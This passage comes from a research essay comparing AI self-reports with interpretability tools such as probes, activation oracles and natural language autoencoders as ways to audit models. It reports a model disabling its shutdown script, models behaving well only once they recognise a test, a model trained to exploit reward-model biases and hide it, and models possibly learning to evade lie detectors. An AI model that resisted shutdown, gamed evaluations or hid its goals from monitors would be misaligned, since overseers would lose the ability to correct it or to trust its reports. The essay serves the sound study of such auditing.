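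Checking self-reports requires a detector because nobody can tell from the text whether they are true. But building the detector requires labelled lies, and labelling a lie takes the same knowledge of the model's internal state that the detector was supposed to provide. Injecting concepts into the model does not fully remove this circularity, because it does not give the model an intention to deceive.

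### Whether interpretability is a reliable judge

The main objection to the validation argument is that interpretability also has reliability problems. Even its simplest tool, the concept vector, may not represent in the model what researchers intend. Anthropic acknowledges this but argues that models correctly named injected concepts across a varied set of vectors, which would be unlikely if the vectors represented something else.

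That reply is reasonable, but it uses self-reports to validate the instrument that was supposed to validate them. This matters little when the model names the right concept, because the vector and the report are unlikely to agree by chance. But if the model fails, it may have been unable to introspect, or the vector may not have carried the concept the researchers thought it did. The model usually failed in Lindsey's experiments, so this ambiguity affects most of the data.

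The deeper interpretability tools have weaker foundations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists as one problem that current methods of decomposing a model lack solid theoretical foundations. Lindsey and Nanda both co-wrote the paper, so the doubt comes from inside the field.

Nanda has taken the doubt furthest. His May 2025 essay set out to refute the argument that people must rely on interpretability to learn whether an AI is safe, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but faking its internal processes seems much harder. He associated this argument with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had written that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and to find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. Nanda later added a note saying that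 he had once believed the argument himself and that it went further than Amodei's explicit claims.

Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* calls this objection an isolated demand for rigour, because it holds black-box methods to a standard that interpretability does not meet either. Interpretability researchers miss things because concepts overlap and their tools make errors, and they have no ground truth to measure their progress against. The main problem is that, although finding a deceptive circuit would be evidence of deception, failing to find one might only mean that nobody looked in the right place. Nanda asks whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, and one commenter thought that existing explanations cover something like 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they address. Nanda concludes that neither interpretability nor black-box methods,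 as currently practised, will give highly reliable safeguards against a superintelligent system, but he still wants to invest in interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

By December 2025 his team had given up the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team will instead pick problems that bear on safety, measure progress on concrete tasks and try the simplest method first. Much of its case rests on the team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team had expected probes built from an autoencoder's features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still values autoencoders for discovering things nobody was looking for, but no longer thinks they justify the field's level of investment.

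The team also found that working with a model's internals is not inherently rigorous. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems, even after the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first, and rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority. After that it always complied, which settled the question of its motives without any analysis of its activations.

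These criticisms weaken some parts of the validation argument more than others. Nanda's 2025 essay is about very high reliability against systems much smarter than people, and a much less reliable check can still be useful. The December post's criticisms apply most strongly to the deep tools, which are needed to verify what a model says about its own mechanisms. They apply less to probes and steering, which people would probably use to build a lie detector. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda called himself a big convert to probes, which he described as simple, boring and effective.

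This pragmatism is a problem for mechanism-level reports, because if researchers stop trying to work out how models compute things, nobody will be able to tell whether a fluent account of a computation is correct. One commenter on the December post objected more generally that scientists rarely know in advance what a breakthrough will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected uses. The team grants that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. It wants reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among many.

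### What a fallible check adds

An unreliable judge can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the witness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists this "decorrelated evidence" among the things interpretability is good at providing. Take the auditor who has heard a denial and now also has a probe for hidden goals. Suppose it stays silent on 30% of the models that have one and on 90% of the models that don't, whatever the models say about themselves. The update gains a second factor:

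odds of H = prior odds × P(denial | H) / P(denial | not H) × P(silence | H, denial) / P(silence | not H, denial)

With the earlier numbers, the chance of a hidden goal is 9.6% after the model denies having one. If the probe also detects nothing, the chance falls to 3.4%. If the probe raises an alarm despite the denial, the chance rises to about 43%, which is enough to justify an investigation even though a false alarm is still more likely. The probe misses almost a third of hidden goals, but it still gives the auditor far more information than the model's self-report.

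Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its release in 2025, shows something similar with behavioural tests instead of self-reports. According to the December post, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. An Anthropic team found a vector for awareness of being evaluated and subtracted it from the activations, after which the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Steering helped because it suppressed the model's recognition of the tests. However, the vector might also have carried concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened but says that researchers have to check for it.

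The benefit depends on the last factor in the formula, which compares how often the probe stays silent among models that have already denied a hidden goal. The benefit disappears if the probe fails in the same cases as the self-report. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark full of them but fail on strategic deception. In the auditor's case, a probe that fires only when the model would have confessed anyway leaves the probability at 9.6%.

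Developers can also create this overlap themselves. If they train a model until a detector stops flagging it, they may stop the model from lying, or they may teach it to represent its lies in a way the detector misses. The two outcomes look the same from outside. The safest course is to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for checking.

Confabulation defeats the check in a different way. A model that has no representation of its own bias will sincerely deny having it. A sincerity probe will then find the denial consistent with the model's beliefs, even though the denial is false. More probes of the same kind would give the same result. Catching the error requires measuring the behaviour or the mechanism rather than the model's beliefs about it.

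A model could also change its activations to match its self-report. Lindsey found a modest version of this ability when he asked models to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about a given word, such as "aquariums". They represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it, and promising a reward for thinking about it had a similar effect. This falls short of hiding a goal, but it means that models partly control their activations, so researchers can't assume that a probe measures something involuntary. The control was incomplete, since the models still represented the word above the baseline level when told not to think about it, and a sensitive enough probe might have found it.

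## The case that the two are merging: language models that describe activations

When an auditor checks a model's denial with a probe, the model's self-report and the researchers' measurement are separate. Some newer methods combine them. Researchers train a language model, usually a copy of the one under study, to take activations as input and describe them in ordinary English. The output reads like a self-report, but researchers get it by reading activations. If these methods work, a funder choosing between introspection and interpretability may be choosing between fields that are partly the same research.

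### Asking a copy about its activations

The first methods needed no training. PatchScopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, inserted an activation from one prompt into a model's processing of another, and the model generated text as if the activation had come from a word in the second prompt. The same year, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about activations, a task they named LatentQA. Their questions were narrow and mostly about the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation.

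Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer a much wider range of questions. An activation oracle receives a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This is ordinary steering, with the strength set by the size of h. The set-up therefore resembles concept injection, except that the researchers trained the oracle to describe what they add.

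The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about conversations whose system prompt the researchers knew, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to guess up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations it was given. Nobody has to label these last examples, because the text contains the answer. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on a single high-end GPU.

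An oracle might only be recovering the text behind the activations. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, which taught the models facts such as Maria Silva's favourite food. They then ran a fine-tuned model on "My name is Maria Silva" and passed the activations to an oracle built from the model before this fine-tuning. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's own weights contained the answer. Oracles for open models named the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. These scores are low, but the extra correct answers must have come from the activations. Oracles also did well in audits of models trained to keep secrets.

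Karvonen and colleagues call their method "black-box interpretability" because an oracle answers a question without showing how it got the answer. Its answers are often wrong, and it gives one even when it has little information to base it on. Researchers working under Neel Nanda in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried using oracles and reported the results in a post titled *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

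### Natural language autoencoders

The question is part of the problem. If a researcher asks an oracle whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle can base a plausible answer on the question alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did away with the question. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, uses two altered copies of the model under study:

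- The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it in four or five short passages.

- The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. It is a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from, with one added linear step that turns its last activation into an estimate.

English text takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of directions. If h is the activation, t the text that the verbalizer writes and R(t) the reconstructor's estimate, training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss:

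L = average of ‖h − R(t)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This training cannot start from unaltered copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries. They cut off texts at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each cut-off text and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The researchers fine-tuned the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This brought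 the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4. But Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, so they are guesses about what the activation contains, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

The two models are then trained jointly. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring R(t) closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a string of separate words and gradients can't pass through it from the reconstruction error to its weights. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, each earns the reward −‖h − R(t)‖², and training makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to how it wrote after the warm start. For three Claude models, the variance explained rose from 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to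 0.6–0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the variance explained went up, which suggests the two copies were developing a private code. To look for one in the final versions, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

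The method takes a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took about a day and a half on 16 GPUs, and the verbalizer writes around 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

### The model that answered in Russian

Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, saved during its training, sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to an English message that touched on suicide and mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" probably didn't cause the switch, because the verbalizer's explanations mentioned Russian at tokens before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". According to the explanations, the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, not English.

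Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five transcripts, with switches into Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted mentions of each language in the explanations. The language of the reply appeared long before the reply began, and mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbalizer that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern.

Because the model seemed focused on the user's "real" language, the researchers suspected that its fine-tuning data included foreign prompts translated into English with the responses left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to search English text for traces of another language and answer in that language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

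This is the method's most convincing success, because the explanations led to a correct prediction about something outside the model. The finding doesn't support everything in the explanations, though. A model that represented Russian only as the likely language of its reply, and represented nothing about the user, could have produced many of the same mentions. Once anyone suspected the data, they could also have found the prompts and responses in different languages without interpretability tools, but it was the explanations that raised the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the same point when they say that they can hardly imagine which question to an oracle would have led them to suspect the data.

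### Invented details and outside checks

Verbalizers also produce false claims about the text. When Opus 4.6 processed the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check such claims against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names and details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

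The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and test them by another method. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the calculator and relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output, showed that the model used both numbers but relied more on its own.

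The explanations suggested that the model planned to end the second line of the couplet with "rabbit". To test this, the researchers edited the explanations to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

These checks show that the activations contain roughly what the explanations describe, and that they influence the output. It is harder to tell whether an explanation correctly describes what a state does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a state that is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose an explanation lists these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list may be all the reconstructor needs to identify the state,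 in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing and the score would hardly change.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how much a false claim weakens the match between an explanation and its activation. The researchers changed one claim in each explanation to make a fluent but false version, then had a surrogate scorer match each explanation to one of 40 activations. The scorer picked the right activation 95.0% of the time with the original explanations and 94.9% with the false ones, compared with 2.5% by chance. Falsifying a claim moved the reconstruction 0.06 degrees further from the true activation, while substituting the explanation of a different activation moved it 23.86 degrees.

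In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen3 8B and tested them repeatedly during training on tasks that resemble an audit. Every score rose steeply during the first 100 steps. After that, some scores fell even as reconstruction kept improving. One of these measured whether explanations mentioned a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem. The verbalizer's reward depends only on how well the activation can be rebuilt, and describing the method apparently helps too little with that to justify many tokens.

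They also tried to fix this by having Claude reward accurate claims and penalise false ones for the last 50 steps, which made the explanations much more accurate about the text. But because nobody can check claims about the model's inner state against the text, they told Claude to neither reward nor penalise them, so the remedy only works on inventions that a reader could already catch.

Explanations also rarely give causes. In the prompt-editing test by Karvonen and colleagues, the autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly attributed the behaviour to that part for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An auditor who wants to know why a model did something still has to infer the cause or run an experiment to find it.

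### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Anthropic most wants to use the method on questions whose answers nobody can observe. One is whether a model has recognised a safety test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in its audit. Sometimes a model writes that it suspects a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect the suspicion when the model doesn't mention it.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if the explanation of the activation at any one of them referred to a test. By this measure, 16% of transcripts showed awareness in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned a suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

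The researchers say they cannot validate these figures against ground truth, because the model's beliefs are unobservable. Instead, they changed conditions that should raise or lower the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Measured awareness was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same.

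This is good evidence that the measure tracks some difference between tests and real use. But Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to all three changes in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested. The researchers claim only that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion, and warn against reading 20% as the share of cases in which the model thinks it is being tested.

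The counting rule alone is a reason for this caution. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test at just 0.5% of tokens, and these errors were independent, about 22% of transcripts (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) would count as aware. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that errors there are rarer than 0.5%, but exam questions look much more like tests and could produce more errors. The rule can also miss awareness. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than were identified from the model's own written remarks, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

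### The audit of a misaligned model

In another test, the researchers knew the right answer because colleagues had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a secret motive. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered the common motive behind the odd behaviour.

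With an autoencoder and no access to the training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the verbalizer over the reply and found a reference to known biases of reward models.

The agent's win rate rose from under 3% to about one in seven, a large relative improvement, but it still failed in most attempts. The researchers judged that the earlier scoring rules gave too little credit to evidence found inside the model, so they added a clause to credit it and adjusted the automatic grader until it agreed with their own marks on 22 reports. The choice of layer also mattered. A verbalizer trained on a later layer often named individual biases but did not mention reward models.

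The autoencoder never trained on the invented documents, but the researchers built it from copies of the misaligned model, which had. Its verbalizer therefore started with the Oxford study in its weights. It may have found the motive in the activation, or it may have seen a hint there and filled in the rest from memory. The oracles that named facts about invented people had no such memory. Researchers could test the two explanations by running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipes. If the verbalizer still mentioned biased reward models, much of what it wrote would be coming from memory.

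### Introspection or interpretability

The researchers describe this work in ways that fit both fields. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* presents oracles as an alternative to the company's main interpretability approach of working out mechanisms. A forum post by the oracle researchers, also titled *Activation Oracles*, says the training teaches models to accept "their own activations" as a new kind of input. Anthropic files natural language autoencoders under interpretability and says the core idea is to train Claude to explain its own activations.

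Li arranges trained explainers along an axis by how much privileged access they have to the model they explain. Explainers whose architecture and training differ from the target model's, such as sparse autoencoders, are at the "extrospective" end. Explainers that share the target's architecture or starting weights come next, and at the "introspective" end the model reasons about itself directly.

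| Method | Starting weights | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A new, small network | One activation | Active features, labelled separately |
| Activation oracle | A copy of the target | Some activations and a question | An answer in English |
| Natural language autoencoder | Copies of the target | One activation | A description in English |
| Asking the model itself | The target | The conversation and all its own activations | An answer in English |

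Oracles and verbalizers fall between introspection and interpretability. They start as copies of the target model, but they receive only the activations that researchers pass to them. Their exact place depends on whether starting as a copy helps them describe those activations. To test this, researchers could train a verbalizer from another company's model on the same activations and compare the two. Li and colleagues' results on describing features suggest that the copy would do better, and that a close relative of the target might do as well as the copy.

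Like the explainers that Li and colleagues trained, oracles and verbalizers describe the original model rather than themselves, so a strict definition of introspection excludes them. In one respect, though, a verbalizer's description is better evidence of internal states than a chatbot's answers about itself, because the verbalizer never sees the conversation and, unlike the chatbot, cannot base its description on earlier replies. It can still draw inferences that go beyond the activation, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which sentence.

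For an auditor, a verbalizer, which is a separate copy of the model trained to describe its activations, has advantages over the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare their method with asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. The model might reach that conclusion only when asked, and it might lie. Training rewards the verbalizer for encoding the activation, so they suggest that it may honestly describe what the target model would hide. This conjecture depends on training having removed any habit of concealment that the copy inherited.

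Bazzani and Mossing found that a verbalizer can also reveal information that a model isn't hiding but still fails to report. They asked Qwen3 8B to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period, using either the text itself or a verbalizer's descriptions of four to eight activations from it. Across 32 wordings of the question, Qwen almost always did better with the descriptions, so its activations held information that it did not use when asked directly. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone, so a capable outside model would need the activations less, at least for these questions.

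A copy may also share the target's inability to put some of the information in an activation into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, might be unable to name the trigger even though mechanistic tools can detect it. A verbalizer and a self-report could then both miss it. Verbalizers also describe what one layer represents at one token, not the algorithm that produced it. If introspection and interpretability are merging, the merger covers reading out concepts but not studying circuits.

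### One project under two budget lines

A funder with separate budgets for introspection and interpretability could fund an activation oracle from either. A MATS fellowship supported the lead author of Karvonen and colleagues' paper, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave grants to two others. Some researchers also work in both fields. Lindsey, who ran the concept-injection experiments, co-wrote the paper on natural language autoencoders. That paper proposes "activation language models" that would answer questions about activations and predict the results of patching experiments without running them. Li and colleagues trained their explainers to predict patching results, among other tasks.

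Overlap of this kind can mislead a funder about whether the fields compete. Take the extreme case in which both budgets, s for introspection and m for interpretability, pay for exactly the same work. The value then depends only on the total:

V(s, m) = f(s + m), so ∂²V/∂s∂m = f″(s + m)

With diminishing returns, f″ is negative, so the two budgets count as substitutes. This is only because the second million dollars for a project buys less than the first, which has no bearing on whether self-report can replace the study of internals.

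The overlap also makes a funder's split between the two fields misleading. For example, a funder might spend $6 million on interpretability and $2 million on introspection, with $1.5 million of each going to models that describe activations. These models would then receive $3 million in total, while self-report in the stricter sense would receive only $500,000. If the funder moved $1 million from interpretability to introspection, the money might go to the same laboratories for the same work.

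It would help to classify grants by what they produce, and to record work that generates descriptions separately from work that tests whether they are true. Training for reconstruction does not provide such tests, so Bazzani and Mossing had to build their own. They call for more tests that resemble real audits and have readily available ground truth.

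## Do reports depend on internal states? Concept-injection experiments and their critics

A verbalizer is a separate copy of a model, so its success does not show that the model itself can report on its activations. Concept injection tests the model directly. The researcher chooses which concept to inject and leaves the conversation unchanged, so a correct report almost certainly depends on the activations. Since Lindsey published his results in October 2025, several groups have repeated the experiment on open models, disputed its interpretation, or searched the models for the components responsible.

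### The experiment step by step

Lindsey began with 50 randomly chosen words. For each one he gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about dust", recorded the activations h just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

v(dust) = h("Tell me about dust") − average of h("Tell me about w") over other words w

He then opened a new conversation in which the user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's neural network and will do so on half of the trials. The model says "Ok", and the user asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Lindsey added the vector to the activations at one layer, from the line break before this question to the end of the reply. In control trials he asked the same question and added nothing.

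Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies against four criteria:

- The model claims to notice an injected thought.
- It names the right concept.
- It claims to notice the thought before it has used the word.
- Its reply is coherent.

The third criterion excludes cases where the model infers the tampering from its own odd text. One trial did not count as a success because the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as feeling like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported a thought about amphitheatres.

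Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the newest models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time. That was at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, so it is closer to a ceiling for this set-up than to a typical rate. None of Anthropic's publicly released models made a false claim in 100 control trials.

These figures make a success much more informative than a failure. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so a success multiplies the odds that a concept was injected by at least 0.20/0.03, or nearly 7. A failure multiplies them by about 0.8. An observer who initially thinks an injection is 50% likely should end up above 85% after a success and at about 44% after a failure.

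The models usually denied weak injections. Sometimes a model denied an injection but mentioned the concept in its denial, as when it wrote that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Under strong injections, the concept dominated the reply, so that a model with the "vegetables" vector wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, as though it had a body. The models noticed some concepts at strengths where they missed others, and they detected abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" best. Detection cannot depend only on the size of the disturbance, because random vectors four times as strong as the usual injection produced a report in only 9 of 100 trials.

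### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey also used a prefilled-word test to see whether a model consults its earlier activations when nobody mentions injected thoughts. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" into its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model normally said it was an accident. It could have reached this answer by working out from the text what it would have said, or by checking its earlier activations for what it had been about to say.

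To test whether the model relied on the text or on its earlier activations, Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations on the original sentence. The text was the same, so a model that relied only on the text should still have disowned the word, but Opus 4.1 disowned it less often. Lindsey also ran trials with an unrelated word to check that injection alone didn't cause the change. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled word had no similar effect, so the model must have drawn on its activations from before the word appeared.

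The result is good evidence that an internal state influenced a self-report, but the mechanism may be ordinary. Lindsey suggests that a circuit compares each word with the model's own prediction for it, which would help the model detect words that users have inserted into its output to get around its restrictions. The effect peaked at a slightly earlier layer than in the main experiment, so he suspects that models have several narrow introspective abilities rather than a general capacity to inspect themselves.

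### Whether injection makes the model say yes to anything

An injected vector might push the model towards "yes" regardless of the question, or make it less sure of its usual "no". Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. The model did not answer yes more often.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used harder controls and repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50. At each model's best layer, Qwen claimed to detect 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. These rates count only intelligible replies and do not require the model to identify the right concept, so they are not comparable with Lindsey's 20%.

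Lederman and Mahowald then kept the story about injected thoughts but asked Qwen whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, none of which was true. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about the other model as often as about itself. Even at one of the better layers, and at the highest injection strength, it answered yes to the question about hands in 29% of trials and to the one about the cow in 16.3%. At that layer, it answered yes more often to the real question, about a thought injected into Qwen itself, than to any of the false ones. Some of the effect therefore survives, but Lindsey's unrelated questions were too easy a control, and a good deal of a raw detection rate reflects a general tendency to agree.

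When a model answers "no" with near certainty, added doubt is also hard to detect. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used controls that the model answered with less certainty. The researchers injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed the opening exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about the injection. Language models store intermediate results for earlier tokens and use them to process later ones, so a trace of the injection remained. The text of the opening exchange was the same with and without the injection, so the model had no odd output of its own to interpret. The researchers measured the probability that the model would answer "yes" instead of sampling replies.

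When the researchers only asked the question, the injection raised the probability of a yes from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model could in principle access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of a yes was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

Injection shifted the answers to obvious questions by less than 0.2 percentage points and the answers to questions of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, by at most 8. It shifted the answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. The largest rise on the injection question was 39.1 points, but under several prompts the answers to commonly missed questions shifted more. Added uncertainty could therefore explain part of the effect, and under some prompts perhaps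 all of it. Random noise of the same size as a concept vector barely changed the answer to the injection question, so any such uncertainty would have to come from concept vectors in particular.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study that Lindsey co-wrote, tested the bias towards yes from the inside. They injected 500 concepts into Google's Gemma 3 27B and sorted them into 242 that the model detected fairly often and 258 that it rarely did. Suppose detection only measured how far a vector v points along some direction d that promotes "yes". Then v and −v could not both work, because

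(−v)·d = −(v·d)

and if one of these numbers is positive, the other is negative. Macar and colleagues took the difference between two concept vectors and injected it both ways round. Among 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions set off a report in 23.3% of cases. Among pairs of rarely detected concepts, the figure was 3.2%.

A single direction, d, still partly determines whether the model detects a concept. When the researchers gave an easily detected concept the d-component of a rarely detected one, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept its own d-component and exchanged everything else, detection fell to 44.4%. The direction doesn't seem to represent doubt either. It promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and suppresses "confused" and "ambiguous", roughly the reverse of what one would expect if injection worked by making the model unsure.

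### Whether the model can name the concept

Lindsey's success rate counts trials in which the model both notices an injection and names the concept, and he considers only the noticing surprising. A steered model tends to talk about the injected concept anyway, so once it has said that it detects a thought, the vector may be enough to make it name the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that this is how the models get the name right when they do. If a model had some grasp of the content, its wrong guesses should at least be close, such as "sea" for "ocean". But Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of its wrong identifications (3,542 of 4,733). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen to name a word, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. Excluding "apple", the wrong guesses still tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever the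 researchers had injected. Lindsey had found a similar pattern in a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, whose false alarms most often named "apple" and "elephant".

Three further experiments separate the two abilities:

- In the second conversation turn, they replaced the model's "Ok" with the concept word itself. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. In control trials the model still never claimed an injection, although it had apparently just said an irrelevant word.

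- They stopped steering at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply. Correct naming dropped sharply, while detection held up.

- They recorded when in the reply each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came earlier than right ones, as one would expect if the steering needed time to pull the model away from its default words.

Lederman and Mahowald think the model really detects an anomaly and then makes up its content. They compare this to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's well-known account of human introspection, in which people make up explanations for their own behaviour after the fact.

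Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more knowledge of content than this. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. Because they shuffled the list and had already switched the steering off, a mere urge to say "death" would not help the model choose the right number. They scored the answers by mutual information, which measures how much one learns about the injected concept X from the model's choice Y:

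I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Identifying nine equally likely concepts perfectly would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits of information. Readings from one of the last layers gave 1.05 bits with the document about introspection and 1.66 bits with the best of 24 prompts. The second figure is roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options to three. Accuracy varied widely by concept. With the best prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

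Lederman and Mahowald object that results like these show only that the effects of steering persist. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point, and their own data support it, since identification was most accurate under a prompt where detection was no better than chance. Across prompts, identification and detection were correlated in this model (0.68) but not significantly in two larger ones.

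The better result needed a list of candidate concepts, which matters for an auditor because anyone who can write the list can also build a probe for each item on it, and the probe would not need the model to cooperate. An auditor with no candidates in mind would have to rely on the model's free answers, which are much worse, especially when the question is vaguer. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies hinted at the injected concept.

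### Tampering with the prompt

Lindsey's trials are either normal or injected, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd" are true on the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel of New York University, adds trials on which only the second is true. In the "gaslight" condition, they leave the activations alone but precede the usual question about injected thoughts with a passage telling the model that it is obsessed with, say, olives and must bring them up in every response.

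In one version, the model could answer only that the researcher had injected a thought or had not. For three of the models, the table gives the percentage of trials on which each claimed an injection.

| Model | No intervention | Injected vector | Manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
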